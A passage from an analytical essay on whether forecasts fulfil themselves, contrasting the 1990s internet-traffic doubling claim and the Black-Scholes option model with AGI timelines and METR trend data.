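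James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, made the claim directly to financial analysts at a meeting about the company's results for the third quarter of 2000. He told them that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and presented this as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* cites the same claim from *Business Week* and from a book by Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Hundt wrote the book after leaving office, so it does not show that regulators acted on the claim.

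Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would have generated 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

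Odlyzko worked for AT&T, which competed with UUNET, but other analysts also rejected the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which implies growth of 1,150% a year. A study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, partly based on Odlyzko's work, put growth at close to 100% a year, and the consultancy RHK estimated 200%.

### Fibre without the traffic

Telecoms companies laid far more fibre than they needed, and much of it stayed unused, or "dark", for years. But the mistake was smaller than the amount of dark fibre suggests, because adding spare strands while a trench is open costs little compared with digging another one later. Better equipment has also greatly increased how much data each strand can carry.

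If the claim had been fully self-fulfilling, the new capacity would have attracted the predicted traffic. Odlyzko's data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, suggest that it did not. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic from the United States on SWITCH's transatlantic link grew 88% a year, while the link's capacity grew 165% a year. The share of capacity in use therefore fell to about

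(1.88 / 2.65)^4.75 ≈ 20%

of its original level. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic rose only a little faster for a short time. This is one academic link, but Odlyzko says that capacity outpaced traffic more generally. Some of the spare capacity was also useful, because users were willing to pay for faster responses.

Crowe's prediction of a fibre shortage may have been self-defeating, because investors who believed it had good reason to pay for more fibre, which made a shortage less likely.

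The traffic claim's contribution to the boom is harder to determine. Odlyzko thinks it "surely helped inflate" the bubble in the shares of optical networking companies, but he measured traffic, not share prices. Telecoms deregulation in 1996 and easy access to capital also encouraged construction. Internet traffic was in fact doubling annually, while traffic on telephone networks was growing only about 10% a year. A company that correctly expected this doubling would have needed eight times the capacity after three years, so the false claim can explain only what companies built beyond that.

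Crowe's remarks show that he tried to persuade investors, and the traffic records show that the predicted demand did not arrive. Without the investors' records, we can't tell whether he persuaded anyone who would otherwise have refused to invest.

### A formula on the trading floor

The Black-Scholes-Merton model is not a forecast of the future, but it predicts what an option should cost if certain assumptions hold. For a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price K, the formula is

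P = K e^(−rT) N(−d₂) − S N(−d₁)

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is today's share price, T is the time until the option expires, r is the interest rate and N is the cumulative normal distribution. The remaining input, σ, is the share's volatility, which traders have to estimate. The model assumes that volatility is constant, so all options on the same share should imply the same volatility, whatever their fixed price.

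MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, studied how this option-pricing model affected the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. They conclude that prices came to fit the model because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage, not because it had discovered an existing pattern in prices. A trader whose sheet of theoretical prices showed that an option was too expensive could sell it and buy the underlying shares to limit the risk. When many traders did this, the option's price fell towards the theoretical price.

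Economics also helped create such exchanges by making derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) respectable again. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, notes that the derivatives market was tiny in 1970 and that many modern derivatives were illegal. By December 2002, outstanding contracts totalled $165.6 trillion. That sum counts the full value of the assets the contracts refer to, so it greatly exceeds the money at risk.

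Traders' use of the model was only one cause. *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model* (2023), which draws heavily on MacKenzie and Millo, emphasises that the model could shape prices only under conditions that outside factors had created. For example, cheaper trading may move prices closer to a model that assumes trading is free, even if few people use the model.

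The formula for pricing options had to be reasonably good before traders' use of it could make it better. *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) discusses what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that authoritative people could have made any arbitrary formula come true. But traders who relied on a bad formula would have sold options too cheaply or paid too much for them, and would have lost money to traders who ignored it.

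The close fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987. Brisset, who re-examined MacKenzie and Millo's argument, says the model was empirically successful from 1973 to 1987. Since the crash, options that protect investors against a large fall have usually cost more than the model predicts. Suppose a share costs $100, the interest rate is zero and options with a fixed price of $100 imply a volatility of 20%. Under the model, a three-month put with a fixed price of $90 should cost $0.71. If traders fear a crash and price the put as though volatility were 30%, it costs $2.02, and no single value of σ can explain both that price and the price of the $100 options.

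The theory may have contributed to its own failure. Some investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from the theory, which made them sell more shares as prices fell and may have deepened the crash. Traders kept using the formula after 1987 but adjusted the volatility they entered for each option. Daily use of the formula therefore did not guarantee that prices would keep matching the model's original predictions.

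This case has unusually good records because options trade constantly. Researchers can compare thousands of market prices with the model's predictions before and after traders adopted it, and ask the traders what they did.

### Which channels AI forecasts share

AI forecasts most resemble the internet traffic claim, because people use them to persuade investors. Odlyzko points out that if the internet really grew 16-fold a year, the first company in a market might gain an unbeatable lead, so no price would seem too high. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its 2023 pitch to investors.

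Both kinds of forecast can also go wrong by extending a short period of rapid growth. If the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, METR's figure for the period since 2019, it will grow about 35-fold in three years. At METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024, it would grow about 5,000-fold. Investors can check both trends because METR publishes its measurements, but Odlyzko could find no hard data for the traffic claim. Demand also looked different during the 2025 AI boom, when Microsoft was short of computing capacity, whereas the share of SWITCH's link in use had been falling.

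AGI forecasts are much less useful for coordination than the chip roadmaps were. A lithography company could read in 1994 that its customers would want 0.18-micron equipment in 2001. A company that makes electrical transformers for data centres can learn almost nothing about how many to produce from a forecast of AGI in 2030. Power-demand forecasts and long-term computing contracts are closer equivalents, because they specify quantities and dates. AI developers' shared belief that more computing power will produce better models may encourage their suppliers to expand, but it doesn't include a schedule.

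AGI dates also lack the regular, practical use that the option formula had. PJM's demand forecast is much closer to the option formula in this respect, because it is an input to the formula for PJM's capacity price. Trend data about AI could gain such a role if governments set specific triggers for reconsidering their plans, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. Examples include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. When the data showed that a trigger had been reached, officials would have to reconsider their plans, although they would still decide what to do.

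Intel required investment proposals to match its roadmap. There is no public record of an AI company requiring proposals to match an AGI timeline, but such a rule would probably appear in an internal investment manual, like the Intel manual that Miller and O'Leary read. They could name Intel only after negotiating their release from a non-disclosure agreement.
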